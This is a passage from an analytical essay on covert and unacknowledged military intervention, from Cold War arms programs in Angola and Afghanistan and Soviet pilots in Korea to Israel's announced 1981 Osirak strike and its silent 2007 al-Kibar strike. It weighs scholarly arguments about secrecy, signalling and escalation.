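Domestic risk took a different form in Afghanistan, where many members of Congress wanted to send the rebels more weapons. Voters were unlikely to punish the president for opposing the Soviet army. The greater danger was that hawks would push him too far. Carson's later work stresses this kind of pressure. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2019) quotes him as writing that secrecy attracts democratic leaders who want to insulate themselves from "hawkish reactions." Aid hidden for that reason may show restraint, but it does not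 show that the president has risked much at home.

### Does choosing secrecy show weakness?

In *Article Review 76*, Lindsey O'Rourke (2017), who studies covert regime change, accepts that covert action uses money and risks both escalation and political trouble at home, but she objects that open intervention does more of all three. She points out that a covert program is cheaper than an invasion, and the government does not have to account for the money in public. States often choose covert action to make escalation less likely. A leader who hides an operation may fear that it is unpopular and be ready to drop it if it comes out. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, said such operations were designed so that they "did not explode in the President's face." A rival might reasonably conclude that a government that chose the cheaper and safer option did not care very much.

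Carson has since given her argument some further support. He told E-International Relations that intervening becomes less risky when rivals keep each other's secrets, and that this may encourage more intervention. The lower risk also makes intervention weaker evidence of resolve.

Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that observers consider what the leader could realistically have done. If law, public opinion or the danger of a world war rules out open force, a rival will compare covert aid with diplomacy or doing nothing, and covert aid will look strong.

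A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a rival thinks a government is equally likely to be determined or half-hearted. A determined government would intervene openly 70 percent of the time, covertly 25 percent and not at all 5 percent. For a half-hearted one, the figures are 5, 35 and 60 percent. If the rival discovers covert aid, it should lower its estimate of the chance that the government is determined from 50 to 42 percent. Now suppose Congress has made open intervention impossible, and governments that would have chosen it send covert aid instead. A determined government now sends covert aid 95 percent of the time and a half-hearted one 40 percent, so the same discovery should raise the rival's estimate from 50 to 70 percent.

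The rival must therefore know whether open force was available. O'Rourke's research suggests it often was. She counted 66 covert and 6 overt American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. In some covert cases, such as those aimed at the Soviet Union or its Eastern European allies, American leaders ruled out open force because they feared a third world war. But in most, she argues, the stakes were too low to justify sending troops. American officials knew that an invasion would have been more likely to succeed in Guatemala in 1954 or in Chile between 1964 and 1973, but they preferred to limit the burden on the United States.

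Aid to the Afghan rebels fits Carson and Yarhi-Milo's answer best, since open intervention would have meant fighting the Soviet army. Guatemala and Chile fit O'Rourke's objection. Angola is harder to place because Moscow would have had trouble telling whether President Ford could not do more or did not care enough to try. So soon after Vietnam, Ford could hardly have sent American troops, and Moscow must have known that. But Joseph Sisco, one of Kissinger's closest advisers, thought Angola was "simply not important enough" for the escalation Kissinger wanted. Kissinger came to believe that the Soviets did not expect Washington to give up détente, its policy of easing tensions with Moscow, over Angola.

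Secrecy also limits how strong the signal can be. Reiter observes that the more troops a state sends, the less likely it is to keep them secret, so a government that needs to make a very large commitment may have to make it openly.

### Deniable coercion today

The Cold War programs mostly supplied weapons for wars that others were fighting. Recent writing discusses a more direct use of secrecy, in which a state damages its rival's property and expects the rival to understand the message. Troitskiy (2026), in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, calls this tacit coercion, meaning deniable attacks below the threshold of war that press an adversary to change its behavior discreetly. His examples are Russian sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic and covert cyber operations.

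Ordinary deterrence relies on explicit threats and clear red lines, whereas tacit coercion leaves the target to work out the warning and imagine what might follow. But it also lets the target give way unnoticed. Troitskiy calls this an off-ramp, and Kurizaki saw the same advantage in private threats. Unlike a private threat, though, tacit coercion comes with no explicit demand.

The target may also decide to do nothing. Western officials can recognize a pattern of attacks in private while playing down each incident in public, and Troitskiy warns that relying too much on such ambiguity may make these attacks normal and encourage more. *War Without End*, from CEPA, a research organization that studies European security, describes how the pattern can go unnoticed. Russia often recruits criminals and loosely connected intermediaries for arson and sabotage. If the police treat each fire as an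 isolated crime, the target does not notice the threat and has no reason to give way to it.

Even a government that sees the whole campaign may struggle to tell what the attacker is demanding. CSIS's *Russia’s Shadow War Against the West* found that, in the attacks it counted, about 27 percent of the targets were in transportation, another 27 percent were in government, and 21 percent each were in critical infrastructure and industry. A fire at a factory that makes shells for Ukraine points to a fairly clear grievance, but a cut cable could relate to almost any dispute between Russia and the countries the cable connects.

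### Demands and limits

Some secret operations carry a precise message, usually because the people who carry them out add an explanation. When the Israeli intelligence service killed the Latvian Nazi collaborator Herberts Cukurs in Uruguay in 1965, its agents left documents about his crimes and a letter signed "Those Who Will Never Forget." Hänni argues that this was also a warning to other Nazi war criminals in hiding. They could understand why he was killed without any government claiming responsibility.

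Weapons alone are an imprecise message. Moscow could see from the American program in Angola that Washington cared about keeping the MPLA out of power, but not what arrangement Washington would accept instead. American officials had not settled this themselves. At the August meeting Colby said he had been telling members of Congress that Angola was moving toward a coalition, and Kissinger called a coalition a "pipe dream." Later that year Kissinger proposed something close to a coalition to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He had to explain the terms in conversation because Moscow could not have deduced them from a shipment of missiles. The superpowers would help negotiate a ceasefire and a government of all three movements, and both would withdraw so that "no one would lose face," but Moscow was not interested. Ford did not order a study to clarify American goals in Angola until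 December, five months after he had approved the arms.

The limits were just as hard to see. The 40 Committee had forbidden the CIA to operate inside Angola, so the aid went through neighboring countries. Yet the committee later discussed sending a raiding party to destroy Soviet fighter aircraft in the Congo and supporting an Israeli commando attack inside Angola. A Soviet adviser who saw American weapons arriving through Zaire while South African troops advanced from the south could not have known about the rule or whether it would last.

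## Soviet pilots over Korea and the line between secret and acknowledged war

The CIA's secret programs in Angola and Afghanistan armed local fighters, whereas in Korea, Soviet and American airmen shot at each other for more than two and a half years without either government admitting it.

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By October a US-led United Nations force had pushed deep into the North, and China was preparing to enter the war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*, Stalin had promised Mao that the Soviet Union would handle the air war, but the vigor of the American response surprised him, and by 10 October he was reconsidering. He still sent pilots the following month.

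The Soviet pilots belonged to the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps. Its commander's summary, the Wilson Center's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953), lists up to 60 combat-ready crews in early 1951 and 120 to 150 from that July. By the armistice of 27 July 1953, they had flown more than 60,000 combat sorties. The corps claimed to have shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft, which is probably too many, and reported losing 319 aircraft and 110 pilots. In the roundtable on Carson's work that Goddard chaired, the political scientist John Schuessler puts the whole Soviet deployment, including anti-aircraft troops, at 40,000 to 70,000 people.

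The pilots wore Chinese uniforms, the historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks. They also stayed over territory their own side held, because Stalin did not want the Americans to capture a pilot and prove he was Soviet. Their first orders kept them between the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, and the coast. Later orders let them cover targets up to 75 kilometers into North Korea.

### What Washington knew and hid

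American pilots heard Russian on their radios. But about a year after the Soviet airmen arrived, the US Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, was still telling the public that China had become "one of the major air powers of the world" (The Washington Times, 2003).

His government soon had much better evidence than overheard voices. The US Air Force analyzed intercepted instructions from enemy ground controllers to their pilots between March and May 1952. The CIA's *Analysis reveals Soviet pilots engaged in 75 percent of Korean air combat* (1952) reported the finding that Soviet pilots flew at least 75 percent of the MiG-15 jets that fought over North Korea, and Chinese pilots only 10 percent. The analysts could not identify the rest. In July 1952, the intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate, *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, which the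 State Department has since published. It referred to a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union. Such estimates went to the president, cabinet-level officials and the National Security Council.

Lineer (1993), in *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement*, a US Army master's thesis based largely on declassified American records, found that the State Department coordinated a policy of keeping Soviet combat over Korea out of the news. The Truman administration kept quiet about it even though it accused Moscow of almost everything else. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's planning staff, later explained that the American public would have demanded retaliation if it had known, and the administration did not want a war with the Soviets.

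President Eisenhower continued the policy even after the fighting ended. In late 1953 his ambassador to the United Nations, Henry Cabot Lodge, accused Soviet officers of commanding prison camps where thousands of captives had died. Lodge could have used the occasion to embarrass Moscow further, but Lineer notes that he said nothing about the wider Soviet part in the war. Most of the story came out only in the early 1990s, through interviews with former Soviet pilots and access to Soviet archives.

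### Combat allowed, admission not

According to Lineer, both governments assumed before the Korean War that direct combat between American and Soviet forces would start a third world war. Such combat then took place almost daily without starting one. Lineer concludes that Korea changed the unwritten rules of the Cold War so that the two sides' forces could fight each other as long as they could deny it.

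Austin Carson built a general theory on this case. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), he argues that major powers hide their part in a local war when they fear it will escalate out of control. He borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theater in which people keep up appearances on stage and behave differently backstage. The Soviet pilots broke an apparent limit on the war, but they did so "backstage," where Washington could see them but the American public could not. Washington then kept the secret, though the two governments had made no agreement and their pilots were still fighting each other. Carson calls this tacit collusion.

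*Secret Wars* (Carson 2018) extends the argument to conflicts from the Spanish Civil War to Afghanistan. Secrecy protects leaders from hawks at home who would demand a bigger response, and it lets them signal to the rival that they want the war to stay limited. The rival nearly always detects the intervention, so that signal does not depend on fooling it.

Public admission makes a good threshold for several reasons. It is close to binary, whereas the Soviet force grew by degrees. The number of combat-ready crews at least doubled in the summer of 1951, but no single addition crossed a line. Everyone, including legislators, allies and newspapers, also hears an admission at about the same time. And a government cannot take an admission back, so a leader who later wants to de-escalate has to withdraw forces publicly.

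Truman already knew that Soviet pilots were flying over Korea, but a Soviet admission would have told Congress and the voters, and they would have known that he knew. He would then have had to defend every day on which he did not retaliate, instead of letting each air battle pass without comment. Admission also has legal consequences. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) cites Alexandra Perina's argument that acts a state refuses to admit cannot serve as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law. A government that admits an attack is, in effect, also claiming a right to carry it out.

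The attacker alone does not decide whether a secret war becomes an acknowledged one, since Washington could have published its intercepts at any time. Lineer reconstructs three options for Washington, which were to disclose the Soviet role, do nothing or actively hide it, though he found no document that sets them out. Disclosure might have failed, since Moscow would have denied everything and Washington may have lacked conclusive proof. If people had believed it, he thinks, public pressure would probably have forced the president to seek a declaration of war. Doing nothing would have left the timing of any disclosure to chance. Lineer's argument assumes that a president could not have resisted public pressure, which is the hardest part of the theory to prove.

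### The price of secrecy

In *Secret Wars*, a review of Carson's book, Shulsky (2019) lists what a state gives up when it intervenes secretly. It may have to send a smaller force with different weapons, its supply lines become more awkward, and it gets no public credit for standing by an ally. These sacrifices also make its restraint believable, because a government that cared only about winning would not accept them.

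Limits on where Soviet fighters could fly in Korea considerably reduced their military value. They could protect the Yalu bridges but could not support Chinese and North Korean troops at the front. Moscow also wanted Chinese pilots to take over, and the Soviet corps commander listed the work of bringing their units into battle among the reasons his own fighters became less effective in 1952. Better American aircraft also contributed.

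China wanted to drive American forces off the peninsula altogether. That aim was too large to pursue in secret, so it openly sent a huge army and called the soldiers volunteers. In Goddard's roundtable, Dan Reiter uses this case to argue that there are many degrees of secrecy. Germany made a real effort to conceal the forces it sent to the Spanish Civil War, whereas Spain let volunteers join the German army in the Second World War with less open government support. Both groups were called volunteers, as were Americans who joined foreign armies without their government's approval. Whether a government admits its involvement is therefore a clearer line than most, but governments can still blur it by calling soldiers volunteers.

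### Would fear of general war have been enough?

Perhaps the war would have stayed in Korea whatever anyone admitted, because neither superpower wanted a world war. Carson's definitions make this difficult to test. He defines large-scale escalation as either a war that spreads across a region or one with large, direct and "publicly acknowledged" combat between major powers. Secret combat cannot meet the second condition however fierce it becomes, so the claim that secrecy prevents escalation is partly true by definition. It is therefore more useful to ask whether admission would have made the war spread.

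China provides a comparison. By July 1952 it had about 680,000 soldiers in Korea, and the American public knew it. Political pressure for a tougher policy was strong. In that year's presidential campaign, Republicans accused Truman of appeasement and called his party's candidate "Adlai the appeaser." Yet neither Truman nor Eisenhower extended the war to China. When Eisenhower's advisers discussed doing so in the spring of 1953, they worried about losing allies, probable Soviet intervention and a general war. A president could evidently fight a Communist power in public without attacking its homeland. The comparison is imperfect because China had no nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had tested one in 1949.

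Geography may also have helped keep the war limited. American intelligence agencies thought Moscow could send more aircraft "under methods presently employed" without serious risk of a wider war, but they doubted that Moscow believed it could send Soviet-flown aircraft over UN-held territory without a grave risk of global war. The "methods" could mean the disguise, the area in which the pilots flew, or both. Restricting where pilots flew also helped protect the disguise, because a pilot shot down over communist-held territory was unlikely to be captured and publicly identified by the Americans. The Korean case therefore cannot show whether the disguise or the geography mattered more.

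Schuessler finds a tension in the theory. If everyone considers a large war disastrous, it is odd that hawks have so much influence and that rivals find it so hard to tell each other they want to avoid one. He suspects that modest stakes explain much of the restraint, because great powers fight secretly in wars they can tolerate losing. He would not expect the same behavior in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Carson replies that even leaders who dread a large war can slide into one through retaliation that neither side intended. That is a reasonable answer on Korea, but it leaves open what leaders would do if they considered defeat worse than escalation.

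Washington may also have had other reasons to keep quiet. Shulsky observes that a government reveals its weakness if it complains about an attack and then does little. The government may also fear that news of the attack will frighten its public or its allies into opposing the war. Both motives fit Korea. American officials thought they needed at least two years to rebuild their forces for a general war, and Eisenhower told his advisers that many Europeans thought global war worse than surrender. Silence would then have protected the government from doves as well as hawks. Nitze and Weathersby both point to hawks, which supports Carson's explanation, but Washington could have had all of these motives at once.

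Jessica Weeks asks why a leader would respond secretly and risk looking passive. Hawks who cannot see the response may punish the leader for weakness, and if it leaks, voters may feel the leader evaded democratic checks. She notes that democracies in Carson's cases usually combined secret operations with open ones. Carson agrees that an open operation can satisfy hawks while a secret one carries the greater danger. Truman was already visibly at war in Korea, so he had evidence of toughness that a president who ignored secret sabotage in peacetime would lack.

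Weeks also suggests that dictators may take more risks and find secrecy easier, in which case the type of government could explain both the danger and the concealment. Carson answers that Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman all used covert intervention. By his count, the theory correctly explains both the outcome and the process in 12 of 16 interventions. Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, finds this kind of success less impressive because Carson defines the theory's conditions so narrowly that it is hard to rebut. The archives show that leaders worked hard to prevent public knowledge because they feared it, but no president made an announcement, so there is no record of how Americans would have reacted to one.

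### When everyone finds out within hours

Winter-Levy complains that Carson says too little about how much easier covert action has become to expose. Commercial satellites, smartphones and social media can reveal an operation without help from any government. Bellingcat, a group of online researchers, identified Russian agents who had traveled to Britain to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal, and British officials reportedly learned of several of its findings only shortly before the public did. Unlike Truman, who had years in which to keep a secret, a government in the British officials' position may have almost no time to decide whether to keep one.

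An American reporter confirmed the presence of Soviet pilots as early as 1951, but both governments went on denying it. Carson expects more of this "open secrecy", in which an intervention is widely known but unacknowledged. In his reply to the reviewers, he concedes that press coverage makes secrecy less effective at controlling escalation, but he thinks some of the benefit remains. He cites clashes between Iran and the United States around 2019, in which observers read covert responses as attempts to calm the situation and overt ones as invitations to a larger conflict.

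Fast exposure probably weakens secrecy's ability to shield leaders from public pressure much more than its ability to signal restraint. Once pictures of a burning building have spread widely, the target's leaders face public anger whether or not the attacker acknowledges the strike. By staying silent, the attacker can still signal that it does not want an open confrontation and leave those leaders room to say that the evidence is incomplete. This helps only if they want a reason to hold back. Survey experiments have tested whether a denial still calms the public when the evidence points clearly to one state.

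### Showing restraint and stating a limit

By staying silent, a government can show that it wants a war to stay limited, but not what the limit is. The Americans learned where Soviet pilots would and would not fly by watching them for months. They could treat the boundary as fairly reliable because Moscow had many chances to cross it and did not, but they still had to guess why Moscow observed it and what would change its mind.

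A single attack on a reactor or a laboratory gives the target no such pattern to study. If the attacker says nothing, the target's leaders may conclude that the attacker wants to avoid a war and still expect another attack the next week. If the attacker publicly stated a limit, the leaders would have a more definite indication of what to expect, but their public would also learn who was responsible.

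## Osirak in 1981 and al-Kibar in 2007: a strike announced and a strike kept silent

Israel destroyed Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor on 7 June 1981 and announced the strike the next day. It bombed another unfinished reactor, at al-Kibar in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007 but did not officially acknowledge the strike until March 2018. Neither Iraq nor Syria struck back, yet commentators often cite the Syrian case as evidence that an attacker can prevent a war by keeping quiet.

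### Begin's decision to announce the raid

Israel had first attacked the Iraqi program in secret. France was building the Osirak research reactor for Iraq, and Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. In April 1979 an explosion damaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse, and an unknown group posing as environmentalists claimed responsibility. Israel Defense's *Operation Opera* also describes the killing of an Egyptian scientist who worked for Iraq, and threatening letters to French employees that stopped work at the site for several months. French officials hinted to Israel's ambassador that they thought Israel had sent the letters. But the project continued, and Israeli planners concluded that no covert operation could end it.

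On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel's military intelligence directorate recommended blaming Iran, which was at war with Iraq and had bombed the same site the previous September. Prime Minister Menachem Begin rejected this advice, later explaining that Iraq would eventually have named Israel, and Israel would then have seemed to lack even minimal courage.

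Begin still did not want to be the first to announce the raid. According to Time's *Attack*, his government had a statement ready on Sunday evening but was waiting for other news reports of the raid. It released the statement the next day, after Amman Radio had described a joint Israeli-Iranian operation. If Israel had blamed Iran alone, that broadcast would have contradicted its story within a day.

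Israel explained the raid and its timing in its announcement, which it circulated at the UN in the *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). It believed that the reactor would start up in July or September and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. The government added that it would "under no circumstances" let an enemy build weapons of mass destruction to use against Israelis, a policy that became known as the Begin doctrine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) notes that many people drew parallels with Begin when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025.

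At a press conference the day after the announcement, Begin went further and promised that Israel would destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it, as JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics* reported. He said Israel would carry on if necessary and stated no limit. This tied his hands in Fearon's sense, but Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, so the promise was never tested.

Begin may also have been speaking to Israeli voters. An election was three weeks away, and the opposition Labor Party accused him of timing the raid for political gain. His Likud coalition won, but a poll before the raid had already put it ahead by 38 percent to 33, after it had trailed by 14 to 44 in January. The result therefore does not show that the raid or the announcement won him the election.

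### Condemnation without retaliation

On 19 June the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted 15 to 0 to condemn the attack. In *Resolution 487* (1981), the Council called on Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats of this kind and to place its own nuclear facilities under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspection. It also considered Iraq entitled to redress for the damage, "responsibility for which has been acknowledged by Israel." Because Begin had announced the strike, nobody on the Council had to prove who had carried it out. One speaker in the debate objected to the publicity as well as the bombing, and accused Israel of "reveling publicly" in the attack.

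The American government was angry, but it limited the punishment. The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel's raid on Osirak* quotes a British report that Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, thought Begin "must have lost control of his senses." President Reagan suspended deliveries of F-16s to Israel, but they resumed within a few months. He also approved Secretary of State Alexander Haig's plan to condemn Israel harshly at the UN while opposing any punishment. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Osirak Air Raid* describes this plan and a memorandum in which the national security adviser told Reagan to treat the raid as a political question, not a legal one.

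Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, reacted with unusual restraint, which the CIA's *Implications of Israeli Attack on Iraq* (1981) attributed largely to his war with Iran. He was trying to use Arab anger at Israel to win over Syria and Libya, Iran's main Arab supporters. He accepted a compromise resolution at the UN although some Iraqi officials opposed it, and his first public speech after the raid left out even his standard criticisms of the United States. According to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints an account by the US National Security Archive, Saddam and other senior officials thought the attack had helped Iraq by winning it international sympathy.

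If admitting an attack puts the target's leaders under pressure to retaliate, Saddam should have felt it. The American analysts thought he had lost prestige and that the raid had strengthened hardliners in his party. But he could present himself as a victim, and he was already fighting a more urgent war. His army also could not easily have reached Israel, because the two countries share no border.

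The analysts saw more danger in Arab countries friendly to Washington, where reactions were most heated. Prominent Jordanians, for example, argued that the United States must have known about the raid in advance and that their government should reconsider its ties with Washington. An attacker that publicly claims a strike may therefore cause more political trouble for its allies' partners than for its target.

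### Iraq's program after the raid

Saddam responded to the raid by trying harder to get a bomb. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources to show that the attack prompted Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons program where none had existed, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was almost able to make nuclear weapons.

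Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that in September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist he had imprisoned, and told him that Iraq needed a deterrent to hold off Israeli aggression. Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked in secret elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their factories.

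Researchers disagree about how much time Israel gained. A bomb needs at least about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of what Osirak could have made in a year ranged from the CIA's 1 kilogram to Israel's 8. Reiter argues that French technicians at the site would have noticed any attempt to make plutonium, and that France would then have cut off the fuel. Jeremy Tamsett argues that the loss of Osirak pushed Iraq into enriching uranium, which proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq would have had no bomb by then even with the reactor intact, because it had not solved several other problems of bomb design.

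They also disagree about whether Iraq already had a weapons program. Saddam certainly wanted a bomb. At a private meeting in March 1979, he proposed getting one from the Soviet Union so that Iraq could fight a long conventional war against Israel (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?*, 2011). *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) concludes that his main aims were offensive. This is consistent with Braut-Hegghammer's finding that Iraq's efforts before the raid were "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, 2025). The raid probably turned an existing ambition into an organized program.

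Most of this evidence concerns the bombing rather than the announcement. Saddam told Jafar that he needed a deterrent because Israel could attack Iraq, which he would have known even if Begin had stayed silent. The announcement may have mattered in smaller ways. Begin had promised to destroy a rebuilt reactor, which gave Iraq another reason to hide its next project. And because everyone knew that Osirak was gone, Iraq could more easily pretend that it had given up its nuclear ambitions.

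### Silence over al-Kibar

Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012) says that in March 2007 Israeli agents broke into the Vienna home of the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission and took secret information from his computer. Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel’s 2007 Bombing* (2018) says that Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, then went to Washington with overwhelming evidence that Syria was building a reactor with North Korean help.

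President George W. Bush had to choose between bombing the reactor, letting Israel bomb it, and trying diplomacy. In an account summarized by the digest Daily Alert, Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, recalled that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted an American strike, partly to rebuild American deterrence. Bush preferred to work through the IAEA. In July he told this to Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, who called the strategy unacceptable. Bush then told his staff to drop the diplomatic plan and say nothing, so that Israel could carry out its own plan.

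Israel and the United States had already discussed who would speak after a strike. Katz writes in *Book excerpt* that Olmert told Cheney the Bush administration could consider whether to take responsibility for an American attack, but that it would remain quiet if Israel acted. Diplomacy would have made such silence much harder to use, because if the IAEA had demanded that Syria give up the reactor, the world would have known about it, and President Bashar al-Assad could hardly have pretended that Israel had bombed nothing important.

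Israel expected Assad to want that pretense. The Daily Beast's *The One Where Israel Bombed Syria* quotes Makovsky's report that psychologists advising the Israeli military had studied Assad for years. They argued that publicly claiming credit would corner him, and that he might not retaliate if Israel stayed silent. Israeli security officials called this a "zone of denial." Assad also had a secret to protect, because Syria had not declared the reactor to the IAEA.

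On 6 September, eight Israeli aircraft dropped 17 tons of bombs on the reactor and killed between 10 and three dozen workers, according to Makovsky's figures in The Jerusalem Post's *'New Yorker' reveals details of Syria reactor strike*. *An Israeli Watershed* (2008) notes that the first report of the raid came from Damascus and that Israel refused to confirm its aircraft had taken part. Syria's state news agency said Israeli planes had dropped some munitions and left without causing damage.

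The raid was therefore nominally covert, though Syria named the attacker. Assad hid from his public that Israel had destroyed a reactor. The "zone of denial" depended more on doubts about the target than about the attacker.

Israel also seems to have sent Assad a direct message. According to *An attack on a Syrian reactor*, an opinion column in The Jerusalem Post, Israel asked Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to tell Assad not to build another nuclear plant. In the same message, Israel urged Assad not to publicize the attack and promised to show similar restraint. If this account is right, Israel could state its terms privately instead of relying on Assad to infer them from the bombing, and both sides could keep to the bargain by saying little.

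Other governments and the public had more trouble understanding the raid. The Forward's *Syrian Airspace* listed theories that Israel had been testing Syrian air defenses, scouting a route to Iran or bombing weapons on their way to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Sources in Washington were already suggesting that the target was nuclear. A government trying to learn from the raid what Israel would tolerate would have had to choose among these explanations.

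### Disclosure in 2008 and acknowledgment in 2018

The United States ended much of the uncertainty on 24 April 2008, when officials told Congress and reporters that Israel had destroyed a nearly complete reactor that Syria had been building with North Korean help. They released photographs taken inside it and compared its design with that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Bush said a few days later that his government had waited because an earlier disclosure might have led to retaliation or a confrontation in the Middle East. He also said he wanted to send a message to North Korea and Iran.

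Syria denied that the building was a reactor. It had already cleared the wreckage and put up another building on the site. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles that Syria could not convincingly explain. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared. The following month the agency's board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

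Israel said nothing officially for another seven years. In March 2018 its military censors lifted their ban on publishing details of the raid, and the military released documents and cockpit video. Several things help explain the timing. Olmert was about to publish a memoir, Israeli journalists had long pressed to tell the story, and Assad was in no position to start a war over a reactor he had lost a decade earlier. Islamic State had also captured the area around the site during Syria's civil war, which made the raid easier to defend in hindsight.

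Israeli leaders also used the announcement to warn Iran. Gadi Eisenkot, the military's chief of staff, said the message of 2007 was the same as that of 1981 and applied to Israel's future enemies. The Washington Institute's *Silent Strike* reports that Olmert had made the connection years earlier, telling Makovsky that Israel could not tolerate a nuclear-armed enemy in Iran any more than in Iraq or Syria. Israel thus kept the attack quiet while Assad might retaliate and publicized it once it was more useful as a warning to Iran. But for more than ten years, the silence kept Israel from openly citing its best recent evidence that it still followed the Begin doctrine.

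### The two strikes side by side

| | Osirak, 1981 | al-Kibar, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Israel will stop its enemies from building nuclear weapons and will destroy a rebuilt reactor | Reportedly, do not build another reactor and do not publicize this attack |
| Audience | Everyone, within a day | Assad at first; other governments and the public through leaks, the American disclosure in 2008 and Israel's admission in 2018 |
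| Retaliation against Israel | None | None known |
| Target's later conduct | A larger, secret program to enrich uranium | No known second reactor; civil war from 2011 |
| Diplomatic cost | Unanimous condemnation by the Security Council and a brief suspension of F-16 deliveries | No Security Council resolution; criticism from the head of the IAEA in 2008 |

The clearest difference is that al-Kibar drew less diplomatic backlash, but Israel's silence explains only part of this. Osirak was a declared reactor under international inspection, and the raid killed a French citizen. Syria had concealed al-Kibar, so it could not ask for compensation without admitting what it had lost. Israel would probably have faced less criticism over al-Kibar than over Osirak even if Olmert had announced the strike.

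Iraq's and Syria's later conduct also has other explanations. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find another supplier. A state with more advanced technology can recover faster and has more people with an interest in continuing the program. Syria had relied on North Korea for its reactor. Iraq had more scientists and more money, and it continued its nuclear work through an expensive war. These differences probably mattered more than whether Israel admitted the attacks.

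Syria's decision to build a reactor raises doubts about how well Israel's public message in 1981 worked. The message was clear to American analysts, who wrote within a month that Israel had made the point that it would not allow an Arab state to develop nuclear weapons. Assad must have known this too, but he went ahead and hid the reactor. Reiter observed in 2005 that Iraq, Iran and North Korea all learned from Osirak to disperse and conceal their facilities. The Begin doctrine may have discouraged other governments from starting a program, but such cases are hard to count.

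### Did silence prevent a war?

World Politics Review's *The Lessons of Israel's 2007 Strike on a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor* credits Israeli leaders with preventing a larger conflict by sparing Assad public humiliation. Events fit this explanation. Israeli planners predicted that Assad would play down the attack if they let him, and he did. He had the ruins cleared away instead of showing them to reporters and demanding revenge.

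However, Assad had good reasons not to fight, whether or not Israel acknowledged the strike. *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* points out that Damascus had recognized since the early 1980s that it was no match for Israel in a conventional war. Assad, like his father, had kept the border with Israel quiet. War would also have drawn attention to the reactor, which he was trying to hide.

In April 2008 the United States revealed to the Syrian public and the rest of the world what Israel had destroyed, and Assad still did not retaliate. This weakens the argument that Israel's silence prevented a war by sparing him public humiliation. But seven months had passed since the strike, Israel itself had not boasted, and Assad could still call the photographs fake, so the disclosure does not show what would have happened if Olmert had claimed the strike on the first morning.

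Osirak shows that a government can announce a strike on a reactor without provoking retaliation. It is much weaker evidence that Israel could have safely announced the 2007 strike, because Saddam was already fighting Iran in 1981, while Assad was not fighting a war in 2007. Syria also bordered Israel and had missiles that could reach its cities.

Two cases with the same outcome may provide very little evidence about the effect of silence. Suppose an announced strike on a weak or distracted rival carries a 20 percent risk of retaliation. If silence cuts the risk to 5 percent, there is a 76 percent chance that one announced and one silent strike will both go unanswered, compared with 64 percent if silence makes no difference. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should become only slightly more confident that silence reduces the risk, moving from 50 to 54 percent,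 after learning that neither Iraq nor Syria retaliated.

Adding more cases would not solve the problem, because governments do not choose silence at random. Israel chose it in 2007 after experts had studied Assad and predicted that he would welcome it. Suppose governments carry out 100 strikes and silence has no effect on retaliation. Half the strikes are against cautious rivals, who retaliate 10 percent of the time, and half are against aggressive rivals, who retaliate 40 percent of the time. If attackers stay silent about 40 of the strikes on cautious rivals and 10 of the strikes on aggressive ones, rivals will retaliate after 16 percent of silent strikes and 34 percent of announced ones, and silence will appear to cut the risk by about half.

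The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a government may keep quiet when it is especially worried about retaliation and announce a strike only when it feels safe. Silent strikes would then appear more likely to provoke retaliation, even if silence reduced the risk. Both motives were probably present in 2007, since Israeli leaders worried about a war with Syria but also believed that Assad would avoid one if given the chance.

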